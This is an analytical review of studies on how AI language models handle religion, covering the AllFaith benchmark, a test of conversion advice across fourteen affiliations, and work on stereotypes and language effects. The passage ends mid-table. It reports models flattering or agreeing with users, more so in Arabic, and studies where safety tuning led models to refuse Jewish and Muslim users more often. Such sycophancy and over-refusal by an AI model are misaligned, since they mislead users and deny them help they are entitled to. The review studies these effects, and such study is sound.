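The researchers started with WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and agreed to share. Software pulled about 1.2 million possible questions from them. Two language models cut these to about 1,100, and the researchers chose 205 of those by hand. They added 138 questions from Latter-day Saint materials, a Jewish nonprofit, and researchers at Baylor and Notre Dame. Of the 343 questions, 150 went into the final test, the AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark.

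The questions cover topics such as grief, forgiveness, marriage and purpose, without mentioning religion. The team asked 27 models each question once, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.20 and several Chinese models. Another language model rated the answers from 0 (no religion) to 4 (mostly religious). The team then counted every rating above 0 as 1, so any mention of a religious idea, practice or leader earned full credit. In an example from the slides of CEFE-AI (2026), the university consortium behind the study, a long answer about happiness earned full credit because it referred to Buddhism.

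Even by such a lenient standard, the models averaged 0.084, or about 13 answers out of 150. *AIs don't like religion* (Vigliarolo, 2026) reports that Grok 4.20 scored highest but still mentioned religion less than 30% of the time. Only 2% of answers contained what the consortium calls "meaningful references", so most of the mentions were probably brief.

In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, Wingate said there was no evidence that any company had suppressed religion on purpose. One of his guesses is that models treat religion as theory and draw practical advice from other sources.

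### The argument from omission

Critics of the models' silence can argue as follows:

1. A source of advice that many people use can harm them by what it leaves out, even if everything it says is true.
2. Religion is relevant to many everyday questions about grief, guilt, marriage and purpose.
3. Models nearly always leave religion out when they answer such questions.
4. So models are not neutral about religion.

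The study gives good evidence that models leave religion out, and few people would deny that omission can do harm. In 1976 the media researchers George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued that groups who never appeared on television suffered "symbolic annihilation".

It gives weaker evidence that religion is relevant to the questions. The researchers told the models that sorted the WildChat questions to keep only those whose answers would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. They therefore assumed that religion was relevant before testing any answers, and they need their survey of the public to support that assumption.

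Omission alone doesn't show a stance, because every answer leaves out nearly everything. Advice on grief isn't biased against Stoics just because it doesn't mention Stoic philosophy. Silence about religion looks more like a stance when a model lists comparable sources of help, such as friends and therapists, but leaves out clergy, as Wingate says models do. A model that consistently does this treats religion as irrelevant, which is a stance in the sense used here. The stance is secular, not materialist, and may be neutral in aim if no developer intended it.

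Wingate told the interviewer that he doesn't consider a "secular rationalist" outlook neutral. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion, goes further, saying that "there is no neutral activity online when it comes to AI" (quoted in Brown, 2026, *Is AI really neutral about religion?*). If Helland is right, an answer that mentions religion isn't neutral either, and developers need a reason other than neutrality to prefer it.

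### What people said they expected

The researchers asked 1,125 American adults to rate ten questions each, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. Ratings were typically about 3 ("maybe"). Religious people gave higher ratings, but non-religious people also saw some relevance, which helps the critics' case.

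Across the 343 questions, people's expectations correlated only weakly with what models did (r = 0.257, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one). Expectations account for about 7% of the variation in the models' behaviour (r² = 0.066). The real relationship may be stronger. The researchers had already filtered out questions such as how to reset a router, on which people and models would surely agree that religion is irrelevant. Each question also had only 32 or 33 ratings, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation.

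The wording of the survey is a bigger problem. Participants read that they would see "ethical, moral or religious questions", which probably made them think of religion. They also read that the questions might come up between "two ordinary people", with no mention of AI. Someone may expect an aunt to bring up God without wanting her to, and may want it even less from a company's software. Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that models avoided religion even where "many users" indicated it might be appropriate, but the participants were not users rating a chatbot's answers.

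Other polls give mixed evidence on what people want from AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, while 46% accepted at least a small role in mental health support. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* reports that one in three adults find AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's, based on Barna's survey of 1,514 American adults in November 2025. Neither Pew nor Barna asked respondents whether a chatbot should suggest seeing a priest. Someone who wants AI kept out of religious advice might welcome that suggestion, because it refers the user to a human.

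### Regret and the age of the universe

One of the researchers' examples supports their argument fairly well. In it, a user admits to making many mistakes over the past year and asks for advice. The survey score for expecting religion in the answer was 63%, but only 4% of the models got credit for mentioning it. GPT-5.4's advice was to write the mistakes down, sort out which could still be fixed, apologise to the people affected and make rules for the next year. The researchers object that this advice left out confession, repentance, absolution and forgiveness.

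Much of GPT-5.4's advice resembles repentance, which in many traditions also involves admitting a wrong, making amends and resolving to change. The benchmark gives no credit for this overlap. However, the answer does leave out forgiveness. A man who was cruel to his mother before she died cannot apologise to her, but many religions teach that he can still be forgiven. The user's mistakes may instead have been bad investments, so the model could first have asked what they were.

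GPT-5.4 also ended by suggesting "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The AI judge gave the answer a 0, although its instructions were to give a 1 for a passing mention of religion in a list of options, and to count religious leaders. A spiritual advisor arguably qualifies. One doubtful score hardly affects an average of 4,050 answers, but the researchers chose to publish this answer as a clear case of silence. They acknowledge that the judge's reliability needs more testing.

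Their other example, "How old is the universe?", is much weaker. The survey score was 65%, about the same as for the question about regret, and no model mentioned religion. Vigliarolo accuses the researchers of wanting unprovable beliefs to get the same consideration as established science. Goodwins (2026), in *LLMs are closer to religion than they appear*, compares their complaint to "teach the controversy", the slogan of a campaign to present creationist objections to evolution in schools. He adds that most religions accept the scientific estimate of the universe's age.

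Goodwins goes too far when he concludes that by "religion" the researchers mean fundamentalist Christianity, since they also wanted the answer to mention old-earth views and the long dialogue between cosmology and theology. But the answer doesn't offer an alternative to faith, unlike a list of therapists and friends that leaves out clergy. The team should have discarded a mainly factual question like this under its rules for filtering WildChat.

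The high score for the universe question also casts doubt on the survey. Participants may have meant that religion might come up in such a conversation, not that an answer would be incomplete without it. DZ Kalman, who interviewed Wingate, pointed out that people may want religion for different reasons in the two cases. Wingate replied that the team had measured only whether religion appeared, and that how a model should respond was a question for the next phase.

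### How the choice of questions affects the results

The benchmark's 150 questions are those with the largest gap between people's expectations and the models' answers, so the average of 0.084 describes the worst cases. This average exaggerates the pattern, but the pattern is probably real, because models also rarely mentioned religion across the full 343 questions.

The researchers' summary also contradicts their results section. In the summary, they write that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about meaning, death and truth than for practical ones about grief or marriage. In the results section, however, grief is among the highest-scoring topics, and meaning and purpose are among the lowest. Figures published in the press agree with the results section. The row on existential questions comes from Deseret News (2026) and the others from Axios.

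| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential or metaphysical questions | 53% | 3% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The selection of questions might explain the contradiction. If models usually mention religion when someone asks what happens after death, the gap on that question is small and the researchers would have dropped it. The remaining existential questions would be those where models left religion out. The summary could then be right about the 343 questions and the results section right about the 150. This is only a guess, which someone with the full data could check. For now, there is little support for the idea that models treat religion as philosophy and leave it out when people are grieving, or for Wingate's guess about why they would.

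### What the researchers want and how critics reply

The researchers do not try to decide which values a model should hold, and they say the goal is "not more religious content in every answer". They also acknowledge that WildChat's users don't represent everyone and that a mention of religion can be shallow or wrong.

Some of the consortium's public statements are stronger. In a press release from BYU, which leads the consortium, Father John Paul Kimes of Notre Dame speaks of what happens when AI "actively excludes religious voices". The study does not show active exclusion, and Wingate himself says he has no evidence of suppression.

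Vigliarolo argues that people who want a religious answer can ask for one, and that models will then give it. Many people do ask. Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026) takes its figure from OpenAI. But people who already think of religion as a source of help are the most likely to ask. The widower may not have been to church for thirty years, and it may not occur to him that a priest would still see him.

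Wingate would like a model to add a sentence that mentions religious perspectives on the question and offers to explore them. For the widower, it might write: "Some people also find help in prayer or in talking to clergy. I can say more about that if you'd like." This takes no position on whether his wife still exists. Even a model that treats an afterlife as unlikely could write it honestly, since the claim is about what helps people. Wingate's main reason is also practical. He worries that chatbots isolate their users, and a congregation could connect them with other people.

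But an atheist who has spent the week hearing that his late wife is in a better place may not want to hear about prayer from a chatbot as well. The offer would also become a formula that people learn to skip if it were repeated across millions of conversations.

A developer could still get a perfect score on the benchmark by ending every answer with "Some people find comfort in religion". Michael Graham, who runs a Christian benchmark for AI, has a related worry about answers that give several faiths about a hundred words each. Wadsworth (2026) quotes him in *AI and Benchmarks*: "It's the illusion of religious literacy without the reality." When a question concerns one tradition, he wants most of the answer to be about that tradition. His proposal doesn't cover cases where the user hasn't mentioned one.

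### Asking the people who receive the answers

*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tests the quality of advice instead of counting mentions of religion. It covers 140 situations, such as a coworker repeatedly taking credit for the user's work, and scores the advice from −1 to +1 by how it would affect a Muslim's character and faith. Telling seven general-purpose models that the user was a practising Muslim raised their scores by 0.34 to 0.60. The models could evidently give better advice by this standard, but mostly didn't until they were told the user's religion.

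Two AI models served as judges in that test, applying a classical collection of Islamic texts. On their scale, competent advice that leaves the user's character unchanged scores 0. In some conversations, the user asks the model to skip the religious part. The scores therefore reflect what a devout adviser would approve of, which is not always what a Muslim user wants.

A more direct test would recruit people who want help with a real problem, including members of several faiths and people with no religion. Researchers would randomly give each person a plain secular answer, the same answer with an offer to discuss religion, or the same answer with an offer to discuss philosophy. The philosophical offer would show whether people just like being offered more. Participants would say how well the answer served them on the day and again a month later, when they would know whether they had acted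 on it. The researchers would report the results separately for each faith and for the non-religious, because an average could hide a strong dislike of the religious offer among the non-religious or a strong benefit for a small faith.

Developers would have little reason to leave out the religious offer if believers found it useful and other people hardly minded it. If believers were just as satisfied with the plain answer, leaving the offer out would matter much less than the survey suggests.

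## Whether models treat religions alike

A model trained to mention religion more often could still speak more warmly of some faiths than of others. The university consortium behind the AllFaith Benchmark tested for unequal treatment in a second study, released together with the one on omission. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models for advice about changing religion and found that none of them treated all religions alike.

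### How the conversion test worked

The researchers chose 14 affiliations: Catholic, evangelical Protestant, mainline Protestant, Latter-day Saint, Jehovah's Witness, Sunni, Shia, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, Bahá'í, atheist and agnostic. In each conversation, a user says they have belonged to one all their life and now feel drawn to another, and asks for the model's thoughts. There are 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs, so the 20 models gave 3,640 replies.

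Asking about each pair of religions in both directions is the main strength of the design. Catholics expect a resurrection and many Buddhists expect rebirth, but that difference is the same whether the user is moving from Catholicism to Buddhism or the other way. The difference in doctrine alone therefore can't explain why a model encourages one move and discourages the reverse.

GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. As a check, six people scored 28 of the replies. GPT-5.4's agreement with them was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, and 88% of its scores were within a point of theirs. This is good, but the sample was small, and both the people and GPT-5.4 knew they were looking for bias. Some of the replies GPT-5.4 scored were its own. It also rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies as 0.8 points more encouraging than people did.

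### Two measures of a model's advice

For each religion r, J is the average score when the user wants to join it, and L is the average score when the user wants to leave it. With R religions, Israelsen and colleagues calculate:

supportiveness = (1/R) × Σ (J_r + L_r − 8)

asymmetry = (1/R) × Σ |J_r − L_r|

The 8 is twice the neutral score, so a model with positive supportiveness tends to encourage change. A model with zero asymmetry is as encouraging about joining each religion as about leaving it.

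A hypothetical model, tested on only three affiliations (Catholic, Hindu and atheist), scores 6 whenever someone wants to become Catholic and 3 whenever a Catholic wants to leave. It scores 5 when an atheist is drawn to Hinduism and 4 when a Hindu is drawn to atheism.

| Affiliation | Joining (J) | Leaving (L) | J + L − 8 | Gap between J and L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Hindu | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
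| Atheist | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 2 |

Its supportiveness is (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1, and its asymmetry is (3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3 = 2. A model that scored 2 for every change would be discouraging but even-handed, with a supportiveness of 2 + 2 − 8 = −4 and an asymmetry of 0. The researchers consider uniform caution and uniform encouragement equally defensible and object only to a mixture.

They rank religions by J − L, which is +3, −1 and −2 in the example. These differences always add up to zero, because every score counts once toward joining one religion and once toward leaving another, so each religion's rank is relative to the others. A model might give 2 to joining Jehovah's Witnesses, 6 to leaving them and a neutral 4 to every other change. The other 13 affiliations would then each appear favoured by about 0.3 points, although the model treated them identically.

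### Which religions the models favoured

On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism most, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism least. All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. They agreed much less about the rest, with no clear majority in either direction for nine of the 14 affiliations. Buddhism looks evenly treated on average only because the models' opposing leanings cancel out. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it.

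Only Anthropic's models tended to discourage change in general. The others tended to encourage it, perhaps because models often flatter users. According to Deseret News, Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the study. Grok 4.20 was by far the most uneven.

Grok's replies about Catholicism and Buddhism show the difference. It told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that one can meditate without leaving the Church, and warned against "spiritual tourism". It told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the attraction might be "what Christians call grace", and that the hope of resurrection can come as a relief. Neither user had asked about life after death, but Grok presented the Catholic answer as a reason to convert. GPT-5.4 scored the first reply 2 and the second 7. The 7 seems too high, because the second reply also told the user not to rush and listed what a former Buddhist might miss.

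The researchers write that no model actively advocated a change of religion, but one of their own examples seems to contradict this. In it, an agnostic feels drawn to the Latter-day Saints. DeepSeek Chat v3.1 answered as if it were a member of the church and suggested that the Holy Spirit might be inviting the user. Asked the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended talking with former members.

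### Where the differences come from

The religions involved account for 30.2% of the variation in scores, and the model accounts for 14.8%. Another 21.1% comes from the interaction between the two, meaning that models differ in which religions they favour. Everything else accounts for the remaining variation, about a third of the total.

Israelsen and colleagues suspect that post-training contributes to the differences between models, because they think the differences are too large to come from pre-training alone. Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that the companies probably pre-train on much the same text, which would support this. But nobody asked base models the questions, so the inference is untested.

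The causes may also vary by religion. Shared training text is a natural explanation where all 20 models agree. Wingate guesses that the models absorbed hostile online commentary about Jehovah's Witnesses. He says developers worked to remove antisemitism and hostility to Muslims from early models, but probably nobody did the same for the Witnesses. He suspects a similar problem with atheists, because many people write that atheists have no morals. Shared text is a worse explanation for the split over Buddhism, which probably owes more to individual developers' choices.

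### What this means for a secular tilt

If post-training had turned models into advocates of a secular outlook, they should encourage believers to become atheists more than they encourage atheists to become believers. On average, they did the opposite. The researchers compared the odds that a model would encourage joining or leaving each group with the odds for Catholicism:

| Affiliation | Odds of encouraging joining | Odds of encouraging leaving |
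|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witness | 67% lower | 58% higher |
| Atheist | 17% lower | 103% higher |

Atheism ranks low mainly because models so readily encouraged people to leave it. They encouraged people to become atheists almost as much as they encouraged them to become Catholics. But they discouraged people from becoming Jehovah's Witnesses, so "disfavoured" means something different for that group than for atheists.

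Some replies discouraged users from giving up religion. When a Catholic felt drawn to agnosticism, Llama 4 Maverick suggested exploring the doubts through prayer, scripture and talks with spiritual leaders. It suggested that a Sunni Muslim drawn to atheism talk to a religious scholar, which could be risky for someone whose family does not know about their doubts. DeepSeek told an atheist drawn to Sikhism that this was a move toward "meaning, community, and ethical living", which seems to imply that atheists cannot find these in atheism.

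Wingate and colleagues measured how often models bring up religion, whereas the conversion test measures how models respond once a user has brought it up. A model can therefore leave prayer out of its advice to a grieving widower and still recommend it to someone who is losing their faith. Developers who only made models mention religion more often might increase the amount of advice that favours some faiths over others.

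The conversion results do not show that models believe in God or an afterlife. A model might rate an afterlife as unlikely and still encourage an atheist who wants to join a Sikh community, because the community would be good for them. Religion News Service reports that Grok was biased in favour of atheists, while OpenAI's GPT was biased against them.

### The claim that models favour agnosticism

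Some news reports seem to contradict the ranking. Christianity Daily wrote that the models endorsed agnosticism most, at 70%. Premier Christian News' *Study finds AI shows bias in religious responses* gives the same figure, along with 63% for the Bahá'í Faith, 61% for Catholicism, 33% for evangelical Protestantism, 32% for Sunni Islam and 3.1% for Jehovah's Witnesses. The average was about 45%.

These percentages appear to come from the consortium's online dashboard, which compares faiths only on questions about joining. Agnosticism can rank first there and still rank near the bottom on J − L, because models encouraged leaving it even more than joining it. Models seldom encouraged people to join Sunni Islam, but they were about equally reluctant to encourage people to leave it, so its J − L is close to zero. Both sets of figures can be right, but "models favour agnosticism" is a misleading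 summary of them.

The third study in the release, *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied* (Carty, Fulda and Reade, 2026), tested no models, so the claim does not come from it either. It reviewed more than 12,000 papers on bias in language models and found that few dealt with religion. BYU puts the share at 0.2%, or roughly 25 papers. Deseret News printed .02%, which would be two or three papers and is probably a mistake.

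The low share somewhat overstates how much researchers have neglected religion. Wadsworth reports that the review counted papers whose primary focus was religion. Several widely used bias tests include religion among many categories, though they mostly detect crude stereotypes and would miss a model being slightly less warm toward converts.

### Bias or reasonable caution

Israelsen and colleagues do not say whether the differences amount to bias, because some may reflect real features of the religions. Wingate, however, calls the unevenness indefensible and told Sinai and Synapses that the goal should be "zero bias".

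Models discouraged joining Jehovah's Witnesses more than any other group, even though Jehovah's Witnesses go door to door to find converts. Judaism traditionally does not seek converts, yet its joining and leaving scores were about equal. A model might reasonably warn a user that it will be difficult to join a religion that does not seek converts, but that explanation does not fit these two results.

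Another possible explanation is that some religions are harder to leave than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned people drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that members may shun relatives who leave, and that refusing blood transfusions has caused deaths. A good human adviser might mention both. But someone who is already a Witness faces the risk of being shunned immediately, so if that risk alone explained the models' advice, they should also have been cautious about leaving. Instead, they were more encouraging about leaving the Witnesses than about leaving Catholicism. This may reflect a judgement that leaving is worth the risk of being shunned, which is a judgement about the religion itself.

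What people lose by leaving a group explains the results for atheism better. Atheists usually have no congregation to lose, and a model can suggest services and books to someone who asks about a religion. A model could therefore respond encouragingly to someone leaving atheism without having a negative attitude toward atheists.

The researchers also reworded the question for three models and four affiliations. In some versions, the user said their family would support any choice. The scores changed, but the affiliations kept roughly the same relative positions. This suggests that worry about the user's present family is not the main cause of the differences, although a supportive family does not prevent members of a religion from shunning the user later.

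Surveys of people who joined and left each religion could help separate these explanations by showing how many lost contact with relatives, how many regretted the change, and how hard it was to be accepted. If the models' scores followed these figures, informed caution would seem a more likely explanation. Fourteen affiliations are too few for a reliable comparison, so researchers would need to add more, including groups such as the Druze that do not accept converts.

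Researchers could test more directly whether models treat religions alike by asking for advice about an invented church. They would keep its rules on belief, money, medicine and former members the same and change only its name, calling it "Catholic", "Jehovah's Witness" or something made up. If the advice changes with the name, the model is responding to the religion's reputation and not only to the rules.

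A supporter of honest uncertainty could accept some uneven treatment of religions. Claude told several users that Jehovah's Witnesses had wrongly predicted the end of the world for 1914, 1925 and 1975, and a failed prediction is some evidence against the group that made it. But the model would have to apply the same standard to every religion. If it raises shunning with a prospective Witness, it should be as ready to raise clerical sexual abuse with a prospective Catholic. Wingate points out that one could write a list of grievances against any religion.

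### Stereotypes about particular faiths

In 2021, Abubakar Abid and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3 mentioned violence in 66% of its completions about Muslims, compared with 5 to 15% for other religions. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites tests as recent as 2025 in which models still linked Islam with violence.

*Divine LLaMAs* (2024) describes a test in which models named the emotions that followers of different religions would feel. The models gave more varied answers for the main religions of the United States and Europe, but strongly stereotyped Hindus and Buddhists. They also refused far more often when the person was Jewish or Muslim. These refusals may result from training models to avoid offensive statements about Jews and Muslims. If so, safety tuning replaced offensive answers with refusals, which still leave Jewish and Muslim users with less help than others.

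Some differences are hard to judge as good or bad. Joshua Tom and co-authors had models write sermons for clergy of different races and religions, according to CSDE's *Tom Publishes Article on Religion and Racial Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington. The sermons for evangelical pastors were easier to read than those for rabbis and imams. The models may have been treating Judaism and Islam as foreign and difficult, or imitating a more scholarly style of preaching. Comparing the sermons with real ones from each tradition would help show which.

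Models may also favour one religion when they simulate debates between believers. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* describes a 2024 study in which the simulated debaters were a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often, whether the prompt was in English, Russian or Arabic.

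## How answers change with language and the user's faith

In the simulated debates between believers, the Christian's advantage may have depended partly on the language. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes what seems to be the same study, but reports that Islam did better in Arabic. This could mean that the Muslim won more often in Arabic than in the other languages, but still no more often than the Christian. A model whose answers vary this way may have several stances on religion, one for each language or kind of user. The Economist's survey plotted each model as a single point, which would hide such differences.

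### Opinions about God in six languages

*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) took 353 opinions from tweets about atheism, abortion, feminism and climate change. It attributed each opinion to "one of my friends" and asked three models from 2024 whether they agreed, disagreed or were neutral. The table shows how often each model agreed, across all four topics.

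| Language | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| Arabic | 45% | 21% | 36% |
| Chinese | 18% | 8% | 43% |
| French | 18% | 12% | 43% |
| Spanish | 25% | 4% | 35% |
| Portuguese | 10% | 6% | 2% |

Arabic raised agreement most in GPT and Claude, while French and Chinese raised it most in Gemini. All three models agreed with a tweet saying that God forbids abortion only when the tweet was in Arabic.

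Switching from English to Arabic seems to have made GPT more agreeable and Claude readier to take sides, but neither change amounts to a belief in God. GPT did not disagree with a single opinion in Arabic, although the tweets included opinions for and against each cause. Claude disagreed with 96 opinions in Arabic and 14 in English, because it gave far fewer neutral replies in Arabic. In Arabic only, it agreed that connection to God creates all good, but also that all religions can be wrong, which an imam would probably reject.

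The evidence of a religious shift is better for Hindi. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models in five languages and found mostly secular answers in English, French, Italian and Portuguese, but some models switched to traditional answers in Hindi. *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026) used a model to choose which members of an imaginary American population would become friends. The model paired people of the same religion much more often when the instructions were in Hindi than in English. The language hardly affected how often it paired people with the same politics.

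### Language compared with the choice of model

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in use in early 2026, in 16 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian and Chinese, and on 14 subjects, including religion. For each subject and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten with neutral instructions. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. A neutral passage counts as leaning toward religion if it resembles the model's own case for religious belief, so the measure does not depend on the researchers' idea of neutrality.

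Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in these neutral passages, subject for 26% and model for 12%. On every subject, including religion, the passages differed more between languages than between models. This is consistent with Han and Liu's earlier finding that survey answers cluster by language. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was between replies to differently worded requests on the same subject in the same language, so comparing one reply in Arabic with one in English would reveal very little about either language.

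A model can answer consistently across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in four languages on 97.9% of questions from Swiss popular votes, while a model from the French company Mistral did so on 50%. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.4 is as consistent on questions about God.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models the same short scenarios in English and Russian and asked them to choose between two defensible actions, such as a more religious and a more secular one. The models' scores changed with the language, but their ranking stayed roughly the same. Models' choices also depended on their role in the scenario. Across the test's two scales, 20 models chose the secular or less obedient option about 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting on a user's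 behalf.

### Three readings of a difference between languages

Suppose a model leans toward no when someone asks in English whether there is life after death, and toward yes when someone asks in Arabic. This could be because it learned the two languages from different writers. Arabic text about death probably quotes the Quran more often than English text does.

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) gives some support to this reading. Jain and Chopra put 20 requests for advice to five models in six languages, without mentioning any culture. When they translated the answers into English, an AI judge could still usually match an answer to the culture of its original language. None of the requests was about religion, but the same effect could bring karma into a Hindi answer about death. Amayuelas and colleagues also found that they could partly predict how one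 model's answers would vary across languages from how the other ten models' answers varied (the average correlation was 0.61). Shared training text would explain that, but so might the translated instructions, which were the same for all the models.

Jain and Chopra found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, so a bias against Hindi in the judge does not fully explain the gap. A Hebrew speaker who asks about the afterlife may therefore get a less thorough account of the arguments than an English speaker, even if the model favors the same view in both languages.

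A second possible explanation is that safety tuning works less well outside English. Developers train models not to flatter users or take sides on contested questions, and Aldahlawi and colleagues suspect that this training carries over poorly to Arabic. The drop in neutral replies from GPT and Claude fits this explanation, but results from newer models fit it less well. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused survey questions most often in Arabic. If safety tuning were simply weaker in Arabic, they should have refused less often.

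Post-training can change how well a model does in a particular language. Jain and Chopra tested two models that different companies had made by further training the same Mistral model. The one tailored to India did best in English and Hindi, and the other did best in English, Chinese and Portuguese. However, they tested quality and did not isolate the effect of safety tuning.

On the third reading, the model adapts to the person who is probably asking. Most people who write in Arabic are Muslims, so it may treat the language as a clue to the user's religion. In that case, changing the language should move its answers toward what speakers of that language believe. Wedgwood and colleagues tested this on four models with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in seven languages including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. They calculated

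gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H),

where B is the model's answer in English, R is its answer in the other language, H is the spread of answers from people who took the survey in that language, and d is a distance from 0 to 1. A positive gain means that the model moved closer to those people.

Changing the language moved the models' answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, but the gain in agreement with speakers' views was only between −0.034 and +0.012. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found only sparse and inconsistent links between models' moral judgements in six languages and the values of native speakers. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), which covers personal dilemmas, Claude gave more weight to the group when users wrote in their own language, Gemini gave more weight to the individual, and GPT-5.4 barely changed. If all three were adapting to the same users, they should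 have moved the same way.

This counts against adaptation as a general explanation, but it does not rule it out for religion, where the clue is stronger and the Hindi results lean in the expected direction. All of the readings could also apply to the same model at once.

To separate these explanations, researchers could first ask the base model the same questions in Arabic and English. If its answers already differ, post-training cannot be the original cause. If the difference appears only in the tuned model, and shrinks when the developer adds safety examples in Arabic, uneven safety tuning becomes the better explanation. To test for adaptation, researchers could have the user say in each language that he is a Christian from Beirut. If the model had been guessing his religion, its Arabic and English answers should now become more alike. Any difference that remains must have another cause.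 All of these tests depend on good translations, since a clumsy one can change an answer by itself.

### Answering as someone from a given country

Models can represent a population much better when the prompt names it. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) asked five OpenAI models, in English, the ten questions used to build the World Values Survey's map. When GPT-4o was told to answer as "an average human being", its answers placed it close to Finland on the map (a distance of 0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10). The researchers then used "cultural prompting", which meant telling the model that it was born and lived in a particular country. Its average distance from 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57.

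The effect of cultural prompting varied widely around the average. The distance fell to 0.36 for Jordan but rose to 2.43 for Finland, so the model resembled Finns much more closely without the prompt. Prompting failed to improve the match, or made it worse, for 29% of the countries and territories.

Newer models are more accurate. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked recent versions of GPT, Claude, Qwen and Gemini, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate what share of a population would give each answer. Naming one of 40 countries cut the models' average error by 61 to 71%. Even then, Claude, GPT and Gemini described countries as slightly more traditional than they were, and Qwen described them as slightly more secular. The models also tended to describe countries as they had been years earlier, about four and a half years for Gemini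 and seven for Claude. A young Muslim whose society is changing quickly could therefore get a picture of what her parents' generation believed.

Ordinary users rarely ask a model to imitate a population, so these results don't show what it tells them. Wedgwood and colleagues compared several ways of mentioning a country. When the user wrote only "I am from Jordan", or named another country, the gain across all topics was between −0.007 and +0.038. When the user asked how someone from that country would answer, it was between 0.019 and 0.075. The improvement was largest on religion, including questions about belief in God and God's importance. The models evidently contain a good deal of information about what Jordanians believe, but they use little of it when a Jordanian asks for the model's own answer.

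### When the user states a religion

Models respond strongly to a stated religion, which is a more specific clue than a country. In Kadous and Olsen's test, described earlier, telling models that the user was a practising Muslim greatly improved their advice by Islamic standards. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* shows how the same response can go wrong. In it, Khan and co-authors had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write 432 exchanges between a financial adviser and a client about buying shares, a house or life insurance. The adviser and client were each Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion.

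Only 12 to 18% of the exchanges were free of religious bias, as the study defined it. When adviser and client shared a religion, the advice almost always used explicitly religious language. Advisers also often appealed to their own faith when the client had no stated religion. Advice about life insurance, which involves death and family, contained more religious language than advice about shares.

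The instructions gave the adviser a religion too, which encouraged the models to write a religious character. Real users seldom tell a chatbot what faith it has. The study also examined only how the advice was framed, so it does not show whether Muslims and Christians received different recommendations. Still, models that almost never mentioned religion in the AllFaith answers about grief brought it into a conversation about shares once the instructions stated someone's faith. They seem to treat a stated religion as a signal to sound religious, largely regardless of whether religion is relevant to the question.

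### Four schools of Islamic law in two languages

Even a model that adapts its answers to a user's religion may give the teaching of the wrong branch. Most Sunni Muslims follow one of four schools of law, the Maliki, Hanafi, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which differ on many details of worship. For example, a Muslim whose father has died abroad may ask whether to hold a funeral prayer without the body. Of the four schools, only the Shafi'i and Hanbali prescribe the prayer.

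In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) built a test called FiqhQA from 120 such questions. They took each school's answer from a standard Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law and asked every question once per school in both English and Arabic, for a total of 960 items. Because the encyclopedia supplies the answers, a difference between languages reflects what the model can recall or express, not its opinion about God. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers from the three best models, in English and then in Arabic. Fanar is a small model built for those two languages.

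| Model | Maliki | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 / 26 | 56 / 30 | 41 / 29 | 49 / 28 | 46 / 28 |
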